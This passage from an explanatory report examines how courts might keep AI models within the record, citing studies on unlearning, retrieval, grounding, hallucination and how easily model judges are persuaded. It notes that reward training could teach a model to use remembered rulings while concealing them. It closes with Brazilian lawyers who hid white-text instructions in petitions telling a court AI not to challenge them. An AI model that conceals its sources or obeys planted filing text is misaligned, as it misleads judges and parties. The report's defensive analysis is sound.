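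However, the software missed 10–13% of the names, and a description such as "the 44th President" can still identify someone. Pronouns also reveal a person's sex. More importantly for courts, much extra-record information contains no names. The software would not change a sentence saying that solar panels last 25 years, so a model trained without names could still have supplied the estimate in the Nijmegen case.

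The models are also very small, with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained on at most 20 billion tokens, whereas leading commercial models train on trillions. Cohen and colleagues had to give them extra training for each test. Nobody yet knows whether a name-free model could become good enough to analyse a construction dispute. It would also know little about particular cases and statutes if the software replaced their names, so the court would have to supply the law along with the facts.

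### Training only on text up to a date

Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Researchers in finance have built many of these models, because a trading strategy can't be tested fairly with a model whose training text shows what share prices did. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several others. TiMaGPT has 12 versions with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT has one for each year from 1999 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) also provides models with yearly cutoffs, and applies the cutoff both in the main training and in the later training to follow instructions.

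Some of the historical models are larger. Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters and comes in versions with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained only on English text from before 1913.

Even these models can pick up later information, because old documents reach researchers through modern scans, editions and catalogues. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", and another with a 1930 cutoff that had knowledge of the president in 1936.

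Historical models seem well suited to legal interpretation. Some judges read a law according to what its words meant when the legislature passed it, and a model trained only on text from that time would be less likely to bring in a modern meaning. Published examples of this use are hard to find. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a related system, LexTempus, which is meant for applying older law to historical cases. It keeps one main model fixed and adds small modules for different legal periods. The modules help the model use the right law but don't remove what the main model knows about later events.

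A date limit is also hard to fit to individual cases, because disputes begin on different dates and each cutoff would require training a separate model. Even an early cutoff would not remove everything a court might want to exclude. A model trained only on data from before the homeowner signed the contract could still contain information about the builder's earlier lawsuits.

### Filtering out topics and unlearning them

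A developer can also filter the training data by subject. Before training begins, software scores each document for how closely it relates to an unwanted topic, and the developer removes the documents with high scores. Developers have used this method mainly for dangerous subjects, such as how to make weapons.

Courts have a harder problem, because what they need to exclude changes with the case. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, but a builder's past lawsuits might be inadmissible in one case and the central issue in another. The developer would also have to choose what to remove before most of the disputes arose.

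Filtering is more practical when a court or vendor trains an existing model further on its own files. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) tested this on 15,496 sentences from court judgments. The researchers trained a small model to avoid memorising names and indirect identifiers, such as words that appear in only one sentence. Their method gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness of the methods they compared. It could stop a court's own files from leaking into later cases, but it can't remove what the model learned earlier.

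Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training. The developer collects some text for the model to forget and some for it to keep, and then adjusts the weights. One common version minimises

(prediction error on the text to keep) − *λ* × (prediction error on the text to forget)

The minus sign means training rewards the model for getting worse at predicting the text it should forget. The number *λ* sets the strength of this reward, and a value that is too high damages the model's other abilities.

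Removed knowledge has often proved recoverable. Unlearning can make a model stop giving an answer without erasing everything in the weights that would produce it. Zhang and Stadie also cite research in which a model used related knowledge to reconstruct what developers had tried to erase. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), a paper on scientific claims, cites three studies from 2024 for its view that unlearning "may have limited success in current forms". A court therefore shouldn't treat a model's failure to answer as proof that the knowledge is gone.

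Lu and Setiawan ran into a similar problem when they tried to remove information about outcomes from the numbers that a model passed to a small fact-checking program. Cutting the eight numbers to one made it much harder for a second program to infer what had happened after the claim. The score for how much the numbers revealed fell from 0.168 to 0.029. But the fact-checker's own score also fell, from 0.607 to 0.512, and some information about the outcome remained in every setting they tried. They concluded that this remaining information was part of what the fact-checker needed to reach a verdict.

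Unlearning makes most sense for information that the model should never use, such as a sealed criminal record that a developer copied by mistake. It is poorly suited to rules of evidence that apply only to one party, one purpose or one hearing.

### Training a model not to use what it knows

Zhang and Stadie argue for leaving the knowledge in place and training the model not to use it. In their method, TEMPO, the model writes several answers to a question about a past event, each with a list of dated facts. A checker counts the late facts in each answer, meaning those from after the permitted date. If any answer in the group contains a late fact, each answer's reward is exp(−0.5*n*), where *n* is the number of late facts in that answer. An answer with none gets 1, and an answer with one gets about 0.61. The model is rewarded for accuracy only when no answer in the group contains a late fact.

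For the legal cases, this training reduced late facts from 2.2% to 0.7% of listed facts for one model, and from 2.1% to 0.6% for the other. The first model's prediction score rose from 0.757 to 0.804, and the second's rose from 0.675 to 0.741. The same model can apply a different date to each case, which neither unlearning nor a fixed cutoff allows.

The training could also teach a model to hide what it remembers. Once a group is clean, the reward depends largely on predicting past rulings correctly, so a model could also earn it by using a remembered ruling without disclosing it. Zhang and Stadie interpret the higher scores as better reasoning from permitted facts. They may be right, but a model that remembered the rulings and listed only permitted facts would look the same. Testing the trained models on cases decided after their original training ended would help distinguish reasoning from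 memory.

### What a court could buy today

An ordinary court can use two of these remedies. It can replace the names in a file, with software or by hand, and it can choose a model whose training ended before the dispute began. *A Language Model from 1913* notes that the cutoff date a developer reports can differ from the date at which the model's knowledge stops, so the second remedy needs some care. The court should also ask the vendor to report any change to the underlying model, because an update could bring in news coverage of an ongoing case.

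The other remedies are still at the research stage or depend on the developer. Name-free and date-limited models are far smaller than the commercial models that courts use. TEMPO needs access to a model's weights and separate training for each kind of task. A court can ask a developer what it filtered out of the training data or tried to make the model unlearn, but the court can't order a new version for each case. Most courts will therefore have to use a model containing knowledge they would rather exclude, and rely on the documents they supply to outweigh it.

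## Does an approved document collection confine the model to it?

Legal AI tools usually retrieve those documents from an approved collection, the fixed set of documents the system may search. A court can choose exactly what this set contains. In the builder's case it might be only the parties' submissions, and for legal research only one state's published decisions. The software can then block retrieval of anything else, which is roughly what vendors mean by a "closed universe". But restricting retrieval doesn't remove the information the model already holds from its training.

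### How retrieval works

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into passages of perhaps a few paragraphs and indexes them. When someone asks one, it scores the passages for relevance and puts the highest-scoring few into the model's context, usually with an instruction to answer from them. The model then writes an answer and cites the passages.

Two common scoring methods are BM25 and E5. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. E5 uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose a judge asks about "defective tiling" and the surveyor wrote that "the ceramic floor finish is lifting". BM25 would find no words in common, but E5 would probably find the passage. BM25 is usually more dependable for exact terms, such as an invoice number.

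Information in the collection can be lost before it reaches the model. Splitting a contract into passages may separate a rule from the exception in the next clause, and a low relevance score can keep an important email out of the model's context. The answer may still look complete and cite real documents.

Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced this combination of search and text generation in 2020 as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A simple version follows this formula:

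*P*(answer | question) = sum over documents *d* of [*P*(*d* | question) × *P*(answer | question, *d*)]

The first factor is the probability that the search picks document *d*. The second is the probability that the model gives a particular answer after reading it. An approved collection controls the first factor, because the search can only pick documents from that collection. The second factor still depends on the model's weights, and therefore on everything the model learned in training. Most products insert several passages at once, which complicates the formula but doesn't change this conclusion.

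Suppose the tribunal asks what it would cost to replace the tiles. The surveyor's report estimates $9,000, but the model learned in training that such jobs usually cost $12,000. The search picks the report 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time it picks an email that mentions the tiles but no price. If the model answers "$12,000" in 2% of cases after reading the report and 40% after reading the email, the overall probability of that answer is:

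(0.8 × 0.02) + (0.2 × 0.40) = 0.096

Nearly one answer in ten would then contain a price from outside the file, although the software never fetched an unapproved document. A search that found the report 95% of the time would lower the figure to 3.9%. Even a perfect search would leave 2%, because the model sometimes gives an outside price when it has the right document.

### When documents conflict with memory or with each other

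Ming and colleagues built FaithEval to test whether models stick to the passages they receive. Some of its passages contradict well-known facts, some contradict each other, and some don't contain the answer. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) cites it as evidence that models can fail to follow their documents when the documents are inconsistent or counterfactual.

An ordinary user would often want a model to reject a passage that contradicts well-known facts, but a tribunal may need the model to accept it. If both parties agree that some tiles cost $50 each, the tribunal will normally decide the case on that basis, even if the model learned in training that similar tiles cost $5.

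*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well leading models keep to a single document. Each prompt in its grounding test contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary, and an instruction to use only that document. An answer is grounded if the document supports every statement that needs support. The answer must also address the request properly, since a model could otherwise score well with vague remarks that nobody could call unsupported. The table compares the results with those from a separate test in which the same models answered factual questions from memory.

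| Model | Grounding score | Score from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

These scores date from December 2025, so they don't cover the models courts can buy now. But they show that a newer model, or one with a higher knowledge score, isn't necessarily better at staying within a document. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest knowledge score, but its grounding score was about five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5.1's grounding score was almost 20 points lower than GPT-5's.

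The true scores may be somewhat higher, because the two AI judges that graded the answers were stricter than people. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human raters on 320 answers, of which the humans considered about 79% grounded. Their figures imply that the GPT-5 judge rejected about two-thirds of the ungrounded answers but also 27% of the grounded ones. The other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rejected about half of the ungrounded answers and 17% of the grounded ones.

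Conflicts between documents are more common in court than conflicts between a document and the model's memory, since the parties usually disagree about something. Assefa and Cho took 1,500 questions from FaithEval and gave a model two documents with incompatible answers to each. They told the model to mention any conflict, but it did so in 35.3% of its answers, and in 22.4% it mentioned the conflict without choosing a side. In one example, the documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning the other date.

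The researchers could often tell from the model's activations which document it was about to follow. They found a direction for this choice, much as Karvonen and Marks found one for race. Pushing the activations one way along this direction raised the share of answers based on the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2%. The signal for whether the model would mention the conflict was separate and weaker. When they strengthened that signal in 109 cases where the model had not mentioned the conflict, the model mentioned the conflict in at most 46.

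However, the main model had only 0.8 billion parameters, and a leading commercial model may be much better at reporting conflicts. A court should test whether its model reports them, because an answer can be one-sided even when the documents support every statement in it. For example, if the surveyor blames the builder for the lifting tiles and the builder's emails blame a leak, a draft could mention only the surveyor's view without making an unsupported statement.

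### Tests on legal questions

In an early test on legal questions, Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots about federal court cases in 2024 and found that they hallucinated between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). In this field, a hallucination is a statement that is false or that the sources don't support, though the exact definition varies by study.

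Retrieval seemed to help, but not enough to justify vendors' confidence. According to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that research tools from companies including LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated more than 17% of the time. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the products and the models behind them have changed.

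A later randomised trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), was more encouraging. It tested Vincent AI, a retrieval tool, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without legal retrieval. Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan Law School's magazine, reports that 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview, in random combinations.

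Both tools improved the quality of the work, and Schwarcz and colleagues found that Vincent did so without introducing more hallucinations. But the trial measured the students' finished work, and a student can notice a strange citation and delete it, so the trial doesn't show that Vincent's own answers stayed within its sources. The result is more relevant to a court where a clerk checks the output than to a system that drafts an award with little supervision.

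Vals' *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialised legal products with ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products were accurate 78% to 81% of the time and ChatGPT 80%, so the specialised databases made almost no difference to accuracy. The databases made more difference to citation quality, on which the legal products scored six points higher on average. ChatGPT's citations were better only for questions that needed the latest information, which it could find on the open web.

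ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law, then answered from its own knowledge. The graders gave some of these answers partial credit. A lawyer might find such an answer useful, but a tribunal that had restricted the system to approved documents would regard it as a breach. A test that rewards correct answers can therefore give a higher score to a tool that goes beyond the approved documents than to one that stays within them.

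The published results may also overstate how well the industry's tools perform. Vals let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public. Neither Lexis nor Westlaw appears in the results. Vals also discloses a customer relationship with one or more participants.

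Small collections don't solve the problem either. A public defender's office gave NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about chosen documents, a small set of relevant briefs and asked it 100 questions. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports problems in 66% of the answers. That figure includes incomplete or overly long answers as well as those with invented citations, so the share that strayed from the briefs must be lower.

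### Counting unsupported claims

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) came closest to measuring whether answers stay within a collection, in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They put 317 questions about a national civil code and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to eight systems, each of which combined a retrieval method (BM25 or E5) with one of four models. They then split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately, and counted those that the evidence contradicted or failed to support.

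Depending on the system and the law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, and most of these contained only one. The best system overall, BM25 with GPT-5, had an unsupported claim in 20% of its answers about the GDPR, although only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported. Its answers averaged about 18 claims, so even a low error rate per claim affected many answers. At the same rate, a draft award with 200 factual claims would contain about three unsupported ones.

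Unsupported claims are not always false. When GPT-5 used E5 on the GDPR questions, 36% of its answers had an unsupported claim, but only 5% had one that the evidence contradicted. This is consistent with the model adding correct information from its training, which a general user might welcome but a court might have to exclude. However, the figures separate the two kinds of error only roughly. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the reported rate of contradicted answers is 17%, but the rate for both kinds together is only 8%, so a single consistent check could not have produced both figures.

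Das and colleagues also examined answers to 142 questions from an independent legal expert. On the civil code, BM25 with GPT-5 gave unsupported claims in 34% of its answers, about four times its earlier rate. A court therefore can't rely on a vendor's figure unless the vendor's questions resemble the court's.

Some questions contain a false assumption, such as one asking how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, when it has no such requirement. On the expert's GDPR questions, BM25 with GPT-5 made an unsupported claim in 31% of answers to false-assumption questions, compared with 16% for general research questions. The difference is uncertain because there were only 26 false-assumption questions. But legal submissions often contain disputed assumptions. If the builder asks the tribunal to decide why the homeowner broke a promise to pay extra for the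 tiles, the system must first check whether the file contains any such promise.

### Required quotations

A developer can require the model to support each factual statement with a quotation. An ordinary program that has the source text can then check each quotation against it, character by character. This catches every invented or altered quotation without relying on another model's judgment.

An accurate quotation can still mislead. Suppose the surveyor wrote, "The tiling would be defective if the adhesive had failed, but I found no sign of this." A draft that quoted only "the tiling would be defective" would pass the check. The program would also miss a passage left out of the draft, because it examines only the quotations in the draft.

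*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation isn't enough, because the source must support the point in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of the proceedings. A case from another state might be real and correctly quoted but not binding on the court. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) lists related errors, including misapplying a real source, leaving out an exception and mistaking which of two sources has more authority. Text matching can't catch these errors without an understanding of the law.

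### Sentence-by-sentence support checks

A support check goes further by comparing the meaning of each statement with the documents. Software splits the draft into sentences or claims, and a model checks whether any passage supports each one. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes one such service. A developer sends it a draft answer, a list of facts and a threshold for citations.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI can check citations in legal documents. Most of their 1,300 test items were excerpts from real appeal briefs, and they planted errors in half of these excerpts. The errors included citations to nonexistent cases, citations that paired one case's name with another's reference, wrong page numbers, slightly altered quotations, and real cases that didn't support the point. The remaining items were model-written summaries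 of court rulings, and many of these summaries were wrong.

The best checkers differed in how many errors they found and how often their flags were right. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, found 84% of the errors. But only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error the researchers had recorded, so a clerk would have spent much of the time investigating false alarms. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8 with similar access, was right in 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 63% of the errors.

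GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the cases that didn't support the point, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, so the checker had nothing to compare the cited ones with. Missing documents also caused false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that didn't turn up in a search of CourtListener, a free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A court that checks drafts only against its approved collection could have the same problem whenever the collection lacks a genuine case.

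Even a perfect support check would miss some problems. If it looks for only one supporting passage, a statement will pass even when another passage contradicts it. A reference to the homeowner's $30,000 settlement offer will also pass if somebody left the unredacted email in the collection. And a supporting document doesn't prove that the model got the statement from it, because the model may have guessed first and then searched for a document to confirm the guess, as in the *LiveBrowseComp* tests.

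### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to answer when the documents don't provide enough support. A system can abstain when no passage scores highly enough for relevance, or delete a statement that fails the support check. Software should enforce these rules instead of leaving them to the model, as ChatGPT's behaviour in the Vals test shows.

A relevance score doesn't measure whether a passage contains the answer. An email about the tiles might score highly on a question about their cost without mentioning a price, so the system would answer when it should abstain. Raising the required score would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also make the system refuse questions that the file does answer.

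A tribunal must decide the case, but it can use a system that abstains on a particular fact. If the file doesn't state the repair cost, the tribunal could ask the parties for it or apply the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses on a point when the evidence is missing.

### What could come from nowhere in the builder's file?

Suppose the system drafts an award in the builder's case after reading the invoice, the surveyor's report and the rest of the file. The draft might contain these statements:

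| Statement in the draft award | Where it could come from |
|---|---|
| The builder invoiced $48,000. | The invoice |
| The surveyor estimated repairs at $9,000. | The surveyor's report |
| That estimate is high for a job of this size. | Knowledge from training, unless a party submitted other prices |
| Builders must work with reasonable skill. | A legal source that the system retrieved, or knowledge from training |
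| A fair allowance for repairs is $7,000. | A judgment about the evidence, and anything that influenced it |
| The homeowner owes $41,000. | Arithmetic, using the invoice and the allowance |

The statement that the estimate is high most clearly breaches the limit. A support check would probably flag it, and the tribunal could then delete it or ask the parties about prices. The system's use of the rule about reasonable skill is easier to fix, since the system can be made to cite a legal source that the arbitrator can read.

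The $7,000 allowance is much harder to check. No document contains that figure, but this doesn't make it improper, because the tribunal's job includes deciding what the evidence is worth. A check that rejected every conclusion without a matching passage would reject most of the reasoning in any award. So if the model left out the sentence about high prices and simply called $7,000 fair, its knowledge of typical prices could lower the allowance, and the check would have no statement to flag.

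The tribunal could require the draft to give a reason from the file whenever it departs from a figure in evidence. That would make the allowance easier to challenge, but the stated reason might not be the real one. A variation on the swap test would reveal more. The tester could triple every sum of money in the file and leave the size of the job unchanged. A model that used only the file should then allow about $21,000 of the surveyor's new $27,000 estimate. If it consistently allowed much less, it would probably be comparing the estimate with prices it had learned in training.

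## Can permitted material distort a decision?

Even if no outside price reached the draft award, the permitted documents could still mislead the model. Someone may have recorded the wrong result for an earlier case in the collection, or the builder may have a better lawyer than the homeowner. Neither problem would breach a limit on sources, because every document involved is approved.

### Past decisions beside a new request

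Organisations that decide many similar requests often keep a file of past decisions. An AI system can retrieve the most similar ones and show them to the model alongside the written rules. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects decisions in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They used requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims, under shortened versions of nine public policies from organisations such as Airbnb, Apple and the US tax agency. They showed the model each request with three past cases that were near-copies of it with a few facts changed. This let them change a past case's recorded outcome while keeping its facts the same, or change its facts while keeping the outcome the same.

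In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covers an advertised amenity that doesn't work but excludes minor inconveniences, so the request could be approved or denied. The study's main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved it in three of six tries when given no past cases.

The researchers then added three weak cases, which should be denied under the rules. In one, the shower head merely sprays a little to one side. When all three had DENY recorded as the outcome, the model never approved the hot-water request in six tries. When the same three had APPROVE recorded, it approved the request every time.

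The facts of the past cases also mattered, but in a less obvious direction, with stronger cases making approval less likely. When no outcomes were shown, the model approved the request six times out of six alongside the weak cases but never alongside three strong ones, such as an apartment with no running water. Ten minutes of hot water looked like "a minor inconvenience" by comparison.

The same pattern appeared across all 65 requests:

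| Outcome recorded for the past cases | Requests approved beside strong past cases | Requests approved beside weak past cases |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| DENY | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Yao and colleagues calculate two measures from these figures. The label effect is the change in approvals when the recorded outcomes change from DENY to APPROVE, averaged over the two columns:

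[(40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1)] / 2 = 39.1 points

The facts contrast is the change from replacing weak cases with strong ones when no outcomes are shown. It is 34.6 − 58.5, or about −24 points.

Some of this is sensible. If Airbnb refunded a guest whose shower head sprayed sideways, a guest with only ten minutes of hot water has a better claim, and a lawyer would argue that. The table fits this reasoning, since approvals were highest when weak cases had succeeded and lowest when strong ones had failed. But the researchers had told the model to apply the written criteria to the facts of the request, and a wrong outcome in an old case doesn't change those criteria. The task is harder for a tool used by a court, because it must follow the outcomes of only those past decisions that bind the court.

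Telling the model not to rely on the recorded decisions reduced the label effect from 39.0 points to 29.1. Warning it instead that the database might contain wrongly recorded decisions, and that the written criteria determine the outcome, reduced the effect to 21.8 points. The difference between the two instructions may be due to chance. More than half of the effect remained with both instructions. Similarly, a warning did not remove the effect of earlier scores in the anchoring tests.

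### Larger models and close calls

Yao and colleagues repeated the test on six other models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also shifted toward the recorded outcomes, by 11 to 28 points. The researchers detected no such effect for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. With a second set of past cases, Sol moved about 8 points away from the outcomes. An average near zero can result from changes that cancel out. In that second set, recording APPROVE raised Opus's approvals on 11 requests and lowered them on 20.

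The facts of the past cases, however, affected all six models' decisions. Approval rates were 13 to 41 points lower with strong past cases than with weak ones, and some of the largest shifts were in Opus and Sol. The results fit two explanations. A model may identify what the request lacks by comparing it with a strong case, or strong cases may simply raise its standard for approval.

Correctly decided cases could also do harm. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the policies alone, and the researchers used their agreed answers as a benchmark. When a search supplied similar past cases with the correct outcomes, Opus agreed with the human answers 20 percentage points less often than it did with no past cases, and Sol 15 points less often. The human answers are only a rough standard, since the policy did not directly settle most of the 40 requests. Still, a court can't assume that adding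 relevant, accurate precedents to a tool will improve the tool's decisions.

These results describe only requests on which DeepSeek's decisions varied. The researchers wrote 310 requests and kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four tries. Past cases would presumably matter less where the rules give a clear answer, so the 39.1 points are not an estimate of how many decisions would change in an ordinary caseload. Four tries also identify such requests only roughly. Over 34 more tries, only 24 of the 65 had approval rates between 25% and 75%, although the label effect was about as large for the other 41.

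The selection also depended on DeepSeek, so some of the requests may not have been close calls for the other models. Sol matched the human answers 95% of the time without past cases, which suggests that many of the requests were fairly easy for it. That may partly explain why the recorded outcomes had so little effect on it.

The past cases were also unusually similar to the requests. When Yao and colleagues instead showed DeepSeek past cases that nearly copied a different request under the same policy, the effect of the labels fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, too small to distinguish from chance. The risk is therefore probably greatest for a tribunal that handles many almost identical disputes.

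### A list with gaps

Past decisions are only useful if the law behind them is still in force, so a legal collection may include a list of which documents have replaced which. The incomplete log in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* was such a list. The researchers took 48 technical internet standards that had been replaced by newer ones and asked models to check answers that cited the old standards. The models could see the title, date and summary of both documents. The researchers then deleted half of the entries from the list, so it showed 24 outdated standards as still in force.

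The table gives the number of those 24 errors that each model caught:

| Model | Documents only | Documents and incomplete list | With a warning that the list was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every model did worse at this task with the list than with the documents alone. In 75 of the 77 misses with the incomplete list, the models passed the answer without raising any objection. The list lowered performance even when it contained no false statement. When its wording was only "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini caught 6 of the errors and GPT-5.5 caught 10.

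The models had reason to trust the list, because a complete one helped. With it, they caught at least 47 of the 48 errors and raised fewer false alarms, although an ordinary lookup program would have done as well. When warned about gaps in the list, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that were still in force, compared with none when it trusted the list.

Legal documents could be harder for a model than these standards. A new standard often repeats the title and summary of the one it replaces, but a contract amendment may look nothing like the original, so a model would be less likely to detect a gap unprompted. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Molfetta and colleagues, in which larger models appeared more likely to rely on false legal sources that looked authoritative. The pattern for recorded outcomes was the opposite, so buying the largest model is not a dependable remedy.

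### Stronger and weaker advocates

In a dispute, the parties choose much of what the model reads and write it to persuade. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much an advocate's quality affects a model's decision. They used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing 1,200 arguments that covered both sides of every case. Twenty model versions, including versions of the advocate models, then acted as judges. In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate.

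Because the researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, each advocate should win half the time if its skill makes no difference. They define persuadability for a pair of advocates as

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of wins for each advocate and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, *p* is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25, which is how far its win rate exceeds 50%.

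Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs, the more successful advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, the strongest and weakest advocates. In each judge's most lopsided pair, the better advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. When the judges were large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that range was about 66% to 79%.

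A low persuadability score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is a good judge. GPT-5 nano, with its reasoning set to the minimum, was among the least persuadable judges, but reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed its decision in 58% of trials, so it seems to have been partly guessing. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model least affected by the reversal, changed 11% of its decisions, which is a lot given that the order has no legal significance.

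Persuadability also varied by country. It was lower for Irish cases than for US cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, and the variation between the three jurisdictions was statistically significant in 13 of the 40. In one version of the test, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the better advocate won about 68% of the time in US cases, 62% in cases from England and Wales, and 56% in Irish cases. Suttle and Lillis had assumed that models know US law best. They take the pattern as a hint that legal substance matters as well as style, because a judge needs some knowledge to recognise a better legal argument. But there were only five cases per jurisdiction, so the difference may come from the cases themselves.

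Another result suggests that substance matters. The researchers had advocates argue against copies of themselves, and gave only one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin.

The study can't show that the models were too easily persuaded, because a good argument is supposed to influence a judge and the study did not test human judges. It does suggest that the models used different criteria from human readers. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. The judge models rated GPT-4o the worst, but neither graduate did. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, so their ratings are not a firm standard.

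The number of arguments each side made also affected models differently. All four versions of Qwen, an open model, favoured the side that made more, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. A lawyer who knew which model a tribunal used could write to suit it.

### Relying only on what the parties file

A system limited to the parties' filings, such as the AI Arbitrator, depends heavily on how well each side presents its case. Suppose the builder hires a construction lawyer and the homeowner writes the response alone. If the homeowner doesn't mention that the contract excluded extra charges for tiling, the model might still find the clause, but no one will have argued that it matters. Letting the model search for better arguments could help the homeowner, but it would also loosen the limit on what the model may use.

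A party who doesn't answer at all is worse off. Suttle and Lillis had models decide a case from the facts, then decide it again with an argument for the opposite result and no reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7% of these trials and Qwen3-32B in 93%. The homeowner could be in this position before the AI Arbitrator, because its timetable may leave no chance to answer the builder's reply.

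The form of the conversation also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when it was given only the new argument, but in 55% when the argument was presented as a reply to its earlier answer. An argument may therefore change the result more easily when a clerk makes it in a chat window, in reply to the model's draft, than when it appears in a filing.

A tribunal can reduce the imbalance without admitting outside material. It could have the system list clauses and exhibits that neither side discussed, then ask both parties about them. The homeowner could also use AI to write the response, which might narrow the gap between the advocates.

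### Instructions hidden in a filing

A party can also try prompt injection, which means putting text in a document or web page so that the model treats it as an instruction. This can work because the model receives the court's instructions and the parties' documents as one long series of tokens. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but the training isn't perfect.

The text can be invisible to people. If a party types a sentence in tiny white letters, the page looks blank there, but software that extracts the words usually ignores their size and colour. Judge Schlegel, in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, asks whether court systems "sometimes ingest one document while the judge reads another". Exhibits carry the same risk as briefs. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) warns in its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) that commands can also be hidden in comments,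 in a file's metadata, or in an image that software converts to text.

Brazilian courts have already received petitions with hidden instructions for AI. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas punished two lawyers in a dispute worth about 842,500 reais, according to Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* puts the fine at $16,000. The lawyers had used white text to tell the court's AI to review their petition but not challenge it, whatever its other instructions, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). The court's own system, Galileu, detected the text, issued an alert and blocked the suspicious content, which the judge then checked, according to the CNJ's decision approving its guidance, *Nota Técnica* (2026). Days after the ruling, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice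 announced that it had found more petitions with hidden prompts. The bar association in Rondônia also provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for the practice, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

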